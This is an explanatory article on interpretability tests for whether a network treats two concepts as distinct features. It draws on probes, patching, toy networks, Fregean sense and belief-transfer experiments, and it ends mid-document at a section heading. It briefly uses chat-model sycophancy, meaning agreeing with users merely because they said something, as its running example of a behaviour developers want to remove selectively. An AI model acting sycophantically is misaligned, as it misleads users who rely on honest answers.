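# Behavioural tests for whether a model treats two internal features as distinct

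## What it means for a network to have one feature or two

Tests of feature distinctness are experiments to determine whether a neural network represents two human concepts with two internal variables or with one. For example, people distinguish flattery from sincere praise. A language model, which is a network that writes text by predicting what comes next, may have a variable for each, a single variable for both, or several variables that divide praise into categories people have no words for. The tests belong to interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, but part of their logic comes from philosophy, where the problem of telling one concept from two long predates computers.

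Whether a model has one feature or two affects how selectively developers can change it. A chat model may agree with a user because the user's claim is true, or merely because the user made it. These two kinds of agreement produce different answers only when the user is wrong. A developer who wants to remove the second kind (sycophancy, a standard test case for selective change) needs to know whether the model has a separate variable for it. If one variable serves both, turning it down will also make the model contradict users who are right.

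### The basic terms

At each layer, a network turns its input into a list of numbers called activations, one for each unit (or neuron). A list of a thousand numbers is also a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and most interpretability work looks for meaning in the directions of that space.

A concept is a way of classifying or thinking of something, named in human terms such as "flattery". A feature is an internal variable of the network that researchers take to carry a concept. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require that a feature's activation predict the concept and that the feature be causally relevant to the concept's presence or expression. Researchers usually model a feature as a direction v. The projection of the activations h onto it, v·h, measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding some of v to h shifts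 the network's behaviour accordingly. Barez and colleagues treat this model as an approximation that works in some settings and fails in others. The term "feature" is also used loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists at least three meanings, including a direction, an entry in a learned dictionary, and a node in a circuit, which is a subnetwork that explains some behaviour.

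Researchers in this area repeatedly use four tools. One is the probe, a simple classifier that they train on labelled examples to detect a concept in a network's activations. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the rest of the network uses it.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of features. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many entries at once. Researchers label an entry by looking at the inputs that activate it most, and sometimes find one concept split across several entries.

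Steering means adding a chosen direction to the activations and observing how the output changes. The direction is often the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of inputs. If the output changes as expected, that is evidence that the direction has a causal influence, although adding it may also change other features.

An interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, uses two runs of the network on different inputs. The experimenter replaces part of the activations in one run with the same part from the other and checks whether the output changes accordingly. If it does, that part carried information the output depends on.

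### Three questions under one name

Whether a network has one feature or two can be a question about vectors, information or use. The question about vectors is whether our methods return two different directions. The question about information is whether any possible method could distinguish the presence of one concept from the presence of the other using the activations. The question about use is whether the network's output depends differently on the two concepts.

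The number of directions in a network can be larger or smaller than the number of pieces of information it holds. Two units may hold exact copies of the same number, which makes two directions but one piece of information. A single unit can also hold two pieces of information. Let p and q each be 0 or 1, and let the unit hold p + 2q. Its value is then 0, 1, 2 or 3, which determines both p and q. A single threshold is enough to read q, but reading p takes a nonlinear function, since p is 1 at the values 1 and 3 but not at 2.

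The gap between information and use is easiest to see in networks small enough to write down.

### Three toy networks

Consider networks with two inputs, p and q, each 0 or 1, and two outputs, f and g. For example, let p be 1 when a claim is true and q be 1 when the user asserts it. Then f is the network's score for the truth of the claim, and g is its score for the user's opinion.

Network A stores one number, s = (p + q)/2, and outputs f = g = s. Network B stores p and q separately and outputs f = p and g = q. Network C also stores p and q separately, but averages them at the last step, so f = g = (p + q)/2.

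| Input (p, q) | Stored in A | Stored in B and C | Output (f, g) of A and C | Output (f, g) of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) |

When p = q, the average (p + q)/2 equals p, so all three networks give the same output. An evaluator who tested only users who were right could not tell the networks apart. A separating input, on which one concept applies and the other does not, can reveal a difference. On (1, 0), a true claim that the user rejects, B gives (1, 0) while A and C give (0.5, 0.5).

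Inputs that separate two features are harder to find than the toy case suggests, because researchers usually specify a concept by collecting examples of it. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, argues that a set of examples underdetermines what the concept means. Where we see an aeroplane, he notes, an image classifier may detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars. If every shiny tube in the collection is an aeroplane, the examples are consistent with both readings, and a probe fitted to them is ambiguous in the same way.

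The separating input distinguishes B from A and C, but no behavioural test can distinguish A from C. A behavioural test feeds in inputs and reads outputs, perhaps choosing each input based on earlier outputs. A and C give identical outputs on all four possible inputs, so their results will match however long the test is. If a network responds differently to (1, 0) and (0, 1), its activations must therefore have differed somewhere, but if it responds identically, they may or may not have.

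Examining the networks' activations distinguishes them immediately. A probe can read p exactly in C, but no probe can do so in A, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) both produce the same activation, 0.5. The difference also matters in practice if someone later retrains only the last step. C can learn to output f = p because its activations still contain p, but A cannot, whatever the training data, until its first step changes too.

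An interchange intervention then distinguishes C from B. The test runs each network on (0, 0) but overwrites the stored p with its value from a run on (1, 1). B now outputs (1, 0), so its two outputs respond to p differently. C outputs (0.5, 0.5), and would do the same if q were overwritten instead. On the three questions, then, B has two vectors, separate information and separate use. C has only the first two, and A has none.

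These are small examples of a general pattern. Barez and colleagues warn that two models with identical input–output behaviour may carry out radically different computations, and Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove this for two-layer linear networks, the family to which A, B and C belong. Such a network multiplies its input by one matrix to get the activations, then multiplies those by a second matrix to get the output. Multiplying the first matrix by any invertible matrix and the second by that matrix's inverse changes the activations but not the output. Braun and colleagues could even arrange one network's activations in the shape of an elephant without affecting its performance on the task. They also show that networks with the same activations can compute different functions, as B and C do. Their simulations extend the pattern to nonlinear networks.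 *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) notes that a given function can have an even wider range of representations in those networks.

However, training is more likely to produce some arrangements than others. Many training methods penalise large weights, and Braun and colleagues show that the linear networks with the smallest weights keep nothing in their activations that the task does not need. In the toy case, if the training data contain only inputs with p = q, all three networks fit them perfectly. The squared weights sum to 4 in B, 3 in C and 2.5 in A, or 2 if A stores (p + q)/√2 and rescales at the output. Penalising large weights therefore favours the merged network when the data contain no separating inputs. Real language models are neither linear nor two layers deep, so this is at most a reason to take merging seriously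 as a possibility.

### Information that a network holds but does not use

Something like Network C, which stores a distinction and then discards it, occurs in trained networks. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers (the architecture behind current language models) to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could read the nesting depth from the activations, and on the harder versions of the task its readings had a correlation of about 0.67 with the true depth. Yet erasing the depth direction from the activations did not reduce accuracy at all. Cutting the link that gives the network access to the bracket it has to match lowered accuracy by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, while cutting a random link lowered it by 0.014.

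Sharma and colleagues also intervened on the signals that determine which earlier positions the network attends to, and found that the decodable directions play a role there, so we can't conclude that the network ignores depth. In such experiments, "unused" means that a particular removal did not change a particular measure.

Probes can also miss information that a network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines networks that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes recover the count well from the positions where the objects are, but patching those positions no longer affects the answer. In the middle layers, patching them changes the answer, although probes recover little of the count there. A probe's failure to find two concepts is therefore weak evidence that the network has merged them.

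Vectors are no better a guide to how a network uses its features. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks down the direction of a probe for true and false statements into sparse-autoencoder features. Features chosen partly by activation statistics flipped the model's behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as the features closest to the probe's direction. The angle between two concepts' probe directions may therefore be large even when the same features drive behaviour, or small when different features do.

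### A unit with several meanings is not a merged concept

Researchers who look at single units often find one that responds to things with no evident connection. Räz cites a neuron that responds to a mix of cats and cars. Such units are called polysemantic. A polysemantic unit alone does not show that the network fails to distinguish cats from cars, or that it has one concept where we have two.

To see why, we can rewrite network B so that its two units hold u = p + q and v = p − q. Each unit now responds to both inputs. The last step recovers f = (u + v)/2 = p and g = (u − v)/2 = q, so the network behaves exactly as before. But u is twice the number s that network A stores. The difference between the networks lies in v, so someone who recorded only u would see the same thing in both, even though network A has merged the two concepts and network B keeps them perfectly separate.

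This also limits what a definition of representation can establish. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) proposes two conditions for a part of a model to represent a concept: the part is active when instances of the concept appear, and removing or manipulating the part removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction. Unit u meets both conditions for p and for q, and so does s in network A. The conditions can therefore show that a part represents each of two concepts, but not whether the network as a whole treats them as distinct.

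Removing units one at a time can mislead for the same reason. Setting u to zero in the rewritten network makes both outputs wrong, which looks like evidence of a shared mechanism. But removing the combination of u and v that encodes p makes f wrong and leaves g unchanged.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found this pattern in networks they had trained on eleven cognitive tasks, such as responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and judging which of two stimuli was stronger. They looked for two sets of units such that deleting either set would damage one task and spare the other, and scored the result with an index that rises as the damage becomes more selective. In networks whose units have a smooth, saturating response (the tanh function), the index was 0.00 when they sorted units by how much each contributed to either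 task, and 0.08 when they searched for the best assignment of whole units. It rose to 0.37 when they first rotated the space of activations, and to 0.47 with more general linear combinations, because the separation lay along directions that did not line up with individual units.

The two tasks have no computation in common, so one would expect them to be easier to separate than flattery and praise. The superposition hypothesis gives a reason to expect units with several meanings even in a network that confuses no concepts. It holds that networks encode far more features than they have dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. Barez and colleagues describe it as plausible but unproven for large language models. If it is right, many features must share each unit, so cats and cars can each have their own direction and still activate the same neuron. Two concepts have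 merged in the way they have in network A only if no combination of units, linear or otherwise, distinguishes them.

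## The philosophical criterion: different attitudes show different concepts

Some pairs of concepts apply to exactly the same things, so no input separates them. "Hesperus" was an ancient name for the evening star and "Phosphorus" for the morning star, and both are the planet Venus. Yet someone who knows both names could believe that Hesperus is a planet while doubting that Phosphorus is. Many philosophers conclude that such a person has two ways of thinking of Venus, and have built a general test on such examples.

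### From Frege to Evans

The test goes back to the German logician Gottlob Frege, who pointed out in 1892 that "Hesperus is Hesperus" is trivial, whereas "Hesperus is Phosphorus" states an astronomical discovery. If a name contributed only the object it stands for to a sentence, the two sentences would mean the same thing, and it would be hard to see how one of them could be informative. Frege concluded that a name also has a sense, which is a way of presenting the object.

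Frege also gave a condition for two sentences A and B to share a sense: nobody can accept either one without immediately accepting the other. Philosophers call this relation equipollence. *Individuating Fregean sense* (Speaks, 2013) takes the condition as its starting point. It implies that A and B differ in sense if someone could be unsure whether they have the same truth value.

Frege's condition concerns whole sentences, but we can apply it to concepts by comparing sentences that differ in a single word. If the sense of a sentence depends only on its words and how they are combined, any difference in sense between "Hesperus is a planet" and "Phosphorus is a planet" must come from the names.

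According to Gareth Evans's test in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), two sentences express different thoughts if someone could understand both at a given time and coherently take different attitudes to them, such as believing one and doubting the other. Bozickovic, in *Slicing Thoughts*, uses a similar rule about conflicting attitudes. The attitude criterion applies Evans's test to concepts. Two concepts differ if a rational subject who grasps both can take different attitudes to thoughts that differ only in which of the two concepts they contain.

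In *Do Demonstratives Have Senses?*, Heck argues for the distinction from how people act, rather than from how English speakers report beliefs. John runs up to a woman and hugs her, partly because he believes she is Susan. She is also Sarah, but John does not know this, and believing she was Sarah might not have led him to hug her. If we describe John's belief only by which person it concerns, we cannot explain the hug. Heck adds that this would hold even if English belief reports ignored the difference. The argument therefore suits subjects whose behaviour we can observe but whose reports we have reason to distrust.

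### What the qualifications are for

Attitudes can differ for reasons unrelated to concepts, and the qualifications in the criterion are meant to exclude them. The subject has to understand both sentences because uncertainty that comes from not knowing the language is no evidence about what the sentences mean. As Speaks notes, a person who knows no German may well be unsure whether two German sentences have the same truth value.

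The subject must be rational because people make mistakes. Someone who is drunk, tired or distracted may accept one sentence and reject another with the same sense, and without this condition the criterion would count every such mistake as showing a new concept. It is hard to say exactly how alert and reflective the subject must be, and Speaks simply calls one who meets the conditions "ideal".

The attitudes also have to be held at the same time. In one of Bozickovic's examples, a woman looking at a ship accepts that it is the QEII and then changes her mind, so she has taken conflicting attitudes to a single thought. If we compared attitudes across time, every change of mind would count as a change of concept.

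The criterion also depends on what "can" means. An astronomer who knows that the evening star is the morning star will not believe something of one and doubt it of the other. Bozickovic holds that she still thinks of Venus in two ways, because a rational person could in principle take the two for different bodies. But if any possibility in principle is enough, the criterion yields far too many concepts. Suppose someone sees the bow and stern of a ship while something blocks her view of the middle, and she assumes she is looking at one ship. She could have taken it for two. The same is true of almost any two parts of anything she sees, so she would have as many concepts of the ship as there are ways to divide it up.

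Bozickovic therefore tightens the rule by requiring that the subject be in a position to take conflicting attitudes. This woman is not in that position as long as she unreflectively treats what she sees as one ship. He argues that the astronomer keeps her two concepts because the two names have different linguistic meanings.

Likewise, whether a network "can" treat two inputs as distinct depends on how much alteration we allow. Network C, which averages its two stored inputs at the last step, cannot respond to them differently as it stands, but it could after retraining.

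### Why agreement is weak evidence

Conflicting attitudes are good evidence of two concepts, but the absence of conflict is much weaker evidence of a single concept. Bozickovic points out that neither his original rule nor the tighter one entails that thoughts are the same whenever the subject cannot take conflicting attitudes to them. Both rules give only a sufficient condition for thoughts to differ.

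Frege's condition is both necessary and sufficient for two sentences to have the same sense, which creates a problem. Any rational person who understands "2 + 2 = 4" and "every cat is a cat" will accept both, so no ideal subject could be unsure whether they have the same truth value. By Frege's condition, the two sentences would then have the same sense, although one is about numbers and the other about cats. Speaks mentions the problem but sets it aside, assuming it has a solution.

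A subject with two concepts may also give matching answers for more ordinary reasons. The subject may know, like the astronomer, that both concepts apply to the same thing. Or the two concepts may call for the same answer to every question asked, as when an evaluator tests a chat model only on users who are right. Agreement is stronger evidence of a single concept when the test includes questions on which someone with two concepts would probably give different answers, but a finite list of questions can't rule out a difference on the next one.

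### One word with two concepts

So far each concept has had its own name. Saul Kripke's *A Puzzle About Belief* (1979) describes a case in which two concepts share one name. Peter hears of Paderewski as a famous pianist and accepts the sentence "Paderewski had musical talent". Later, in different company, he hears of a Polish nationalist leader and prime minister called Paderewski. Peter doubts that politicians have musical ability, so he concludes that these are two people and, speaking of the statesman, accepts "Paderewski had no musical talent". They are the same man, but by the attitude criterion Peter has two concepts of him.

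Speaks contrasts Peter with Paul, who knows there is only one Paderewski. "Paderewski is Paderewski" is trivial for Paul but could be informative for Peter. The criterion must therefore apply to particular uses of a sentence rather than to the sentence in general. Speaks argues that we cannot say which uses belong together without already having a standard for sameness of sense.

Kripke himself drew a more cautious conclusion. We normally assume that people believe what they sincerely assent to. By that rule, Peter believes both that Paderewski had musical talent and that he had none, yet he could not discover the mistake by logic alone. Kripke thought that our ordinary practice of attributing beliefs may break down in such cases, and he drew no conclusion from them about whether one name can replace another in a belief report. He also mentioned "furze" and "gorse", two words for the same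 shrub that people normally regard as synonyms. A speaker who learned them separately could wonder whether they name one kind of plant or two. By the attitude criterion, she has two concepts, although a dictionary would give both words the same meaning.

Words are therefore an unreliable guide to concepts. This complicates experiments on language models, because the experimenter usually has to present concepts in words. Suppose a model assigns a high probability to the truth of "Hesperus is a planet" and a low one to "Phosphorus is a planet". It may have two separate representations of Venus, or it may have processed "Phosphorus" as the name of the chemical element.

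### The reply that the names have the same content

Millians, named after John Stuart Mill, reject Frege's explanation. They hold that an ordinary name contributes only its bearer to the content of a sentence. In *A Puzzle about Kripke's Puzzle*, Foster quotes a direct statement of this thesis by Nathan Salmon. On this view, "Hesperus is a planet" and "Phosphorus is a planet" have the same content, and a person who accepts one and rejects the other has failed to notice that the content is the same.

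Millians must then explain why "Hesperus is Phosphorus" seems informative. One option is to appeal to pragmatics, or what speakers convey beyond the literal content of their words. Someone who says the sentence typically conveys that the bright object in the evening sky is also the one in the morning sky, which is informative even if the literal content is trivial. In *A Pragmatic Defense of Millianism*, Båve explains the apparent counterexamples to Millianism this way.

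Speaks also mentions another option, which appeals to coordination between uses of a name. When we hear "Hesperus is Hesperus", we take for granted that both words stand for the same thing, but we don't when we hear "Hesperus is Phosphorus". On this view, the two sentences differ in how their parts are related, even though each name contributes only Venus.

Bozickovic reports an objection from Robert Stalnaker, who thinks the possibilities we use to tell beliefs apart should be genuine ones, not just things a person could suppose for lack of information. If Hesperus is Phosphorus, there is arguably no genuine possibility in which they are two planets.

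These replies concern content, so they weaken a test for features less than they weaken a theory of meaning. A Millian can agree that a person who has not connected the evening star with the morning star has two internal states for Venus. The coordination account even seems to require something like this, since the person must have two items to link or fail to link. The pragmatic account is a bigger problem for the test, because it allows responses to two sentences to differ even when the concepts involved are the same. A language model may likewise continue two equivalent sentences differently because they tend to occur in different kinds of text. Experimenters therefore need to vary the wording while keeping the concept fixed, and check that the responses differ less than they do between the two concepts.

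### Telling symbols apart by what they do

Counting a thinker's internal states directly requires a rule for when two states are the same. This is an old problem for the language of thought hypothesis, which holds that thinking is the processing of symbols in an inner language distinct from any public one. Schneider (2009), in *Lot, CTM, and the elephant in the room*, objected that the hypothesis's defenders had no plausible account of what a mental symbol is.

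Her own answer, according to The Brains Blog's *On Individuating LOT Symbols*, is that a symbol's total computational role determines which symbol it is. To find that role, one takes the laws that describe processing within the mind, replaces the symbol's name with a variable, and sees what place the variable occupies in them. A review of her later book, *The Language of Thought*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that on this approach symbols get their content from the things they refer to. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" can then correspond to two symbols with different roles but the same content, which accommodates part of both the Millian and the Fregean views.

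Schneider's rule distinguishes p from q in both toy networks, but the attitude criterion distinguishes them only in network B. In B, the stored p affects only the output f, and the stored q affects only g, so they have different roles and B responds to them differently. In network C, equal changes to p and q have the same effect on the output, but different inputs set them. Their total roles therefore differ, so C has two symbols by Schneider's rule. The attitude criterion does not distinguish them because C's responses to p and q do not differ.

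The usual objection to total computational role is that no two people would ever share a symbol, since any difference in how they use it would make it a different symbol. The Brains Blog reports one of Schneider's replies, that cognitive science also has broader laws that do not range over symbols, and these could still cover both people. The objection has less force when all the comparisons are within one network, but a similar problem remains. Hardly any two directions in a large trained network will have exactly the same effects, so if every difference in role counted, almost every direction would be a separate feature. Researchers therefore have to decide which differences matter and how large they must be.

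### An agent with two files for one animal

*Computational Thought Experiments for a More Rigorous Philosophy and Science* (Oved, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2024) proposes studying such questions with simulated agents in simulated worlds, where the designer can see everything. In its example, a toddler called Abby hears coyotes howling outside her grandmother's house at night. She opens a mental file, a labelled store of what she believes about a kind of thing, and records that these creatures are monsters. The next day she sees coyotes at a zoo, thinks they are a new kind of animal, a sweet sort of dog, and opens a second file.

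Abby is now in the same position as Peter. She believes that the animals in one file are monsters and the animals in the other are sweet. By the attitude criterion, she therefore has two concepts, although both files are about coyotes.

A week later Abby makes the opposite error. She sees wolves on television, thinks they look like the zoo animals, and adds them to the zoo file, which now covers two kinds of animal. If she learns something about wolves as a kind, she will presumably apply it to the zoo coyotes too. She could still like one particular animal and fear another, so a conflict of attitudes is evidence of two concepts of a kind only if the thoughts are about the kind.

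Oved and colleagues see no point in asking whether Abby has *the* concept of a coyote. They would describe her individual files, run the simulation, and watch how well she coordinates with other people and with her surroundings. This works for Abby because her designer knows where the files are. They note that she could have a neural network instead, with distributed patterns in place of files, and then an observer would first have to work out how many files there are. They do not think the approach extends to large language models. In their view, these models represent nothing because they do not treat their text as coming from a world outside them.

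### What can stand in for an attitude

If a language model represents nothing, it has no attitudes and the criterion cannot apply to it. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) defines generalised propositional attitudes, which represent how things are or set a goal, as beliefs and desires do, but do not require a mind. A thermostat can have them, since it represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and aims at 70. The definition leaves open whether AI systems have real beliefs. The attitude criterion requires only that they have states that help to predict and explain their behaviour in a similar way.

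Chalmers stresses that knowing which concepts are active in a system is not enough to determine its attitudes. The concepts of killing and of humans are both active whether the system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The same proposition can also be the content of a goal or a belief. He notes that a sparse-autoencoder feature that researchers had labelled "sycophancy" is active when the model is being sycophantic, but a system can be sycophantic without having the concept. Anyone testing whether a model distinguishes flattery from sincere praise must therefore specify whether they are measuring how it classifies other people's remarks or its own tendency to flatter.

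In a language model, at least three measurable quantities can play the part of attitudes.

The probability a model gives to an answer is the closest analogue of belief. Chalmers calls the numerical counterpart of belief "credence", the degree to which a subject takes something to be true. An experimenter can ask a yes-or-no question and calculate P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)) from the model's next-word probabilities. If the result is 0.9 for a question about one concept and 0.4 for the same question about the other, the gap is analogous to a difference in belief.

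Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what came next. In base 2, a word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with probability 1/1024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. The experimenter can measure surprisal without asking the model a question. They can write a text that violates an expectation tied to one concept, write a matching text for the other, and compare the model's surprisal on the two.

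The last thing to measure is action, as in the case of John's hug. Chalmers cites a classic principle that, roughly, a system desires an outcome when it acts in a way that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true. If a model that can use software tools takes different steps when a task describes a remark as flattery than when it describes the same remark as praise, its choices are also evidence that it has different concepts of the two.

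Chalmers asks whether a language model's attitudes are about the world or mainly about words. He thinks such models can represent at least the structure of the world, but admits that the question is tricky. He notes that studies of methods for changing a stored fact found that models handle "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately. He takes this as a sign that the methods are sensitive to words rather than concepts, though a strict application of the attitude criterion might count two concepts here.

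For a model, the experimenter can replace the requirement that human subjects understand both concepts with a check that the model answers ordinary questions about them correctly, and the requirement that they be rational with a check that its answers stay stable when the wording changes. Models' answers often change with the wording, and Chalmers compares such cases to people who are in between believing something and not believing it. If a model's answers about flattery vary as much from one phrasing to the next as they differ from its answers about praise, that difference is not evidence that the model treats flattery and praise as distinct concepts.

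Whether a model holds two attitudes at the same time depends on whether they are in its weights or its activations. Chalmers distinguishes dispositional attitudes, which a network would store in its weights, from occurrent ones, which are currently active and would be in its activations. A tester can compare dispositional attitudes that a model holds at the same time by questioning it in two separate conversations without changing the model. Asking both questions in one conversation gives a less clean comparison, because the first answer becomes part of the input for the second. If someone retrains the model between the questions, a difference in its answers may only show that its attitude changed over time.

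### From Fodor's conditions to unit tests

Lovering and Pavlick, in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022), made an early attempt to turn a philosophical theory of concepts into experiments. They started from the work of Jerry Fodor, who developed the standard version of the language of thought hypothesis, rather than from attitudes. Fodor required that concepts act as causes and effects in the mind, that they apply to things in the world, that they combine into thoughts and further concepts, that many are learned, and that different people can share them. Lovering and Pavlick left out learning, which they considered uncontroversial for networks, and built four tests from the rest. The term "unit test" comes from software engineering, where it means a check that one piece of a program meets its specification.

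They used artificial images in 18 classes with invented names such as "dax" and "blick". Each class combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two kinds of outline. A dax, for example, consisted of ovals in a horizontal layout with clean outlines. They tested five image networks, three of them pretrained on other images, and trained linear classifiers on the networks' activations to assign the class names.

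| Test | What the system must do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Give the right label when one visual property changes and the rest of the image stays the same | About 98% correct |
| Token of type | Represent a concept in such a way that a probe trained on some classes can also detect it in others | Above 99% on the probe's own classes; about 75% on new ones after the narrowest training, and higher after broader training |
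| Modular | Lose one concept, but keep the others, when the experimenter removes it from the activations | Largely passed |
| Causal | Stop using the removed concept to assign labels, but keep using the others | All five networks failed |

The modular and causal tests bear most directly on distinctness. To remove a concept such as layout, Lovering and Pavlick found the direction that best separated examples of the different layouts and erased it from the activations. Probes could then no longer detect layout reliably but could usually still detect shape and outline, which suggests that the concepts had separate directions. Yet the classifier that assigned the names still distinguished layouts far better than chance. When Lovering and Pavlick erased more directions, the classifier got worse on all the concepts, including those they had meant to leave alone.

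Lovering and Pavlick suggest that the networks may represent "horizontal oval" as a unit of its own, in addition to "horizontal" and "oval", and that the classifier relies on that unit. They also say the removal method may have caused the failure, since it erases only linear information and they applied it mainly to the networks' final output. The failure is therefore weak evidence that the separate concepts play no causal role.

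In another version of the experiment, each class had its own colour in most of the training images. When colour matched class in 99% of them, the networks with previous training still correctly labelled 75% of test images in which the match was broken, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Even when colour matched class in every training image, these networks classified by shape rather than colour about half the time. A network can therefore keep two concepts distinct when its new training data never separates them, if earlier training has already taught it to tell them apart.

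All four tests depend on images that the experimenters could label as having one property and lacking another. No image could show Hesperus without Phosphorus. To test such a pair, an experimenter has to teach the model something about one and see what it then accepts about the other.

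## Testing by belief: does what is learned under one concept carry over to the other?

Suppose an experimenter teaches a model that Hesperus has no moons and then asks whether Phosphorus has any. If the model accepts the claim about Hesperus but remains unsure about Phosphorus, it takes different attitudes to the two thoughts, as the attitude criterion requires. If the two beliefs change together, the model may have a single concept for both names.

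### The test step by step

The experimenter first chooses a claim on which the model has no firm opinion and writes two versions of it, one using a and the other using b. Here a and b can be names, such as "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus", or words for general concepts, such as "flattery" and "insincere praise". The experimenter then asks the model whether each version is true and calculates its degree of belief in each from the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no".

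The experimenter next teaches the model the claim under a only, most simply by stating it in the prompt. Two other methods are fine-tuning, which continues the model's training on sentences that state the claim, and knowledge editing, in which an algorithm calculates a small change to selected weights so that the model gives the new answer. The experimenter then asks both questions again.

The transfer ratio is the change in belief under b divided by the change under a. We measure both changes in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are

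L(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)),

and the transfer ratio is

T = (L(b after) − L(b before)) / (L(a after) − L(a before)).

In an invented example, teaching raises the model's belief under a from 0.10 to 0.90, which moves the log-odds from −2.20 to 2.20, a change of 4.39. Belief under b rises from 0.10 to 0.20, a log-odds change of 0.81. The transfer ratio is 0.81/4.39, or 0.18.

Log-odds are better than probabilities here because the two beliefs may start at different levels. A belief that starts at 0.95 can rise by at most 0.05, however strong the evidence. Evidence of a given strength always adds the same amount to the log-odds, by Bayes' rule. Evidence that raises one belief from 0.10 to 0.90 multiplies its odds by 81, and the same evidence would raise another belief from 0.50 to about 0.99. The ratio is meaningful only if the teaching worked, because dividing by a tiny change under a can give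 almost any number.

### A ceiling and a floor

A ratio of 0.18 is hard to interpret on its own, because the wording of a question can change a model's answer even when the concepts stay the same. Semenov and Sennrich (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks*, examined factual questions made by inserting names into fixed templates, which often produced bad grammar in languages such as Czech. Llama-2 7B ranked the right answer first for 58% of the Czech facts with the templates, and for 67% when Google Translate translated whole sentences instead. In Croatian there was almost no difference. If the sentence containing b reads less naturally than the one containing a, the transfer ratio may fall for the same reason.

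The experimenter can estimate a ceiling by rewording the question while keeping a in it. They can estimate a floor by asking the original question about an unrelated name, c, since the teaching may have just made the model more likely to say yes. Suppose belief rises from 0.10 to 0.80 for the reworded question and from 0.10 to 0.15 for c. Their ratios are 0.82 and 0.11, so b's ratio of 0.18 is only about a tenth of the way from floor to ceiling.

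An unrelated name can set the floor too low when a and b are similar. Someone who learns that robins carry a certain parasite may reasonably think sparrows are more likely to carry it too, without confusing the two birds. A second floor should therefore measure transfer from a to something similar that the model clearly distinguishes from a. If transfer to b is no greater than this, it is no evidence that a and b share a concept.

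### What models already believe under different names

Models learn many facts about people and places during ordinary training, often mainly under one name. Researchers can therefore test whether those facts are available under other names without teaching the model anything new. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models the same factual questions about an entity under the title of its Wikipedia article and under other names that redirect there. For example, the open model Pythia-12B answered "DJ" when asked for David Guetta's occupation, but "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back.

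In a preliminary test on 14,489 pairs of questions, Pythia-12B was right under one name and wrong under the other 23.7% of the time. This figure understates the inconsistency, because the 6,775 pairs that the model got wrong under both names count as consistent. Judging from the counts, when the model was right under the main name, it was wrong under the other about 40% of the time. In the main experiment, the models were most consistent when only the spelling changed and least consistent for aliases and abbreviations. Larger models were often more consistent than smaller ones in the same family, but none was perfectly consistent.

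The names are not entirely separate either. Nishida and colleagues counted how often the training text mentioned each entity under any name and how often it used each particular name. With the frequency of the particular name held constant, accuracy was still higher for entities that the text mentioned more often overall. The partial correlation was weak, at 0.146 for the less usual names in Pythia-12B, but even a weak correlation would be surprising if the model learned about each name independently.

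The activations show a similar mixture. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, tested whether five models (GPT-2, two sizes of Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral) group different mentions of one entity and keep mentions of different entities apart. They used about 160,000 sentences in which each name was labelled with the entity it referred to. They fed each sentence in twice and recorded the activations at the end of the name's second occurrence, because these models process text from left to right and the activations at the first occurrence cannot reflect the words after the name.

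They then scored the clusters on two measures. Purity is high when a cluster contains mentions of only one entity, and inverse purity is high when it contains all of that entity's mentions. A combined score of 1 means that the model separates the entities perfectly. With ambiguous names, such as "Georgia" for the country and the US state, the models scored about 0.8 to 0.9. With entities that go by several different names, they scored 0.66 to 0.8. (The two ranges are not directly comparable, because the data were grouped by name in one case and by entity in the other.)

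The grouping develops as the network processes the text. In Llama-2 7B, the score for entities with several names rose from 0.3 at the input to 0.81 at layer 8, then fell in later layers. The score was lower for entities whose names have little in common, such as the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés, which scored 0.5.

These scores may overstate how clearly a model separates entities in normal use. Before measuring the clusters, Sakata and colleagues reduced the activations to 20 dimensions with linear discriminant analysis, which uses the entity labels to find the directions that best separate the groups. High scores show that such directions exist, but not that the rest of the network relies on them. The method can also miss a confusion between two entities, such as Barack Obama and Michelle Obama, if the data mention only one of them.

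Sakata and colleagues also tested behaviour by having Llama-2 7B complete sentences such as "[X] was founded in" for 20 organisations whose names were similar to each other and 20 whose names were very different. On average, the model gave its most common answer for an organisation 71% of the time in the first group and 39% in the second. They attribute the difference to how well the activations group the names, but the two groups contained different organisations, and the model may have known less about those in the second.

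### Teaching a fact under one name

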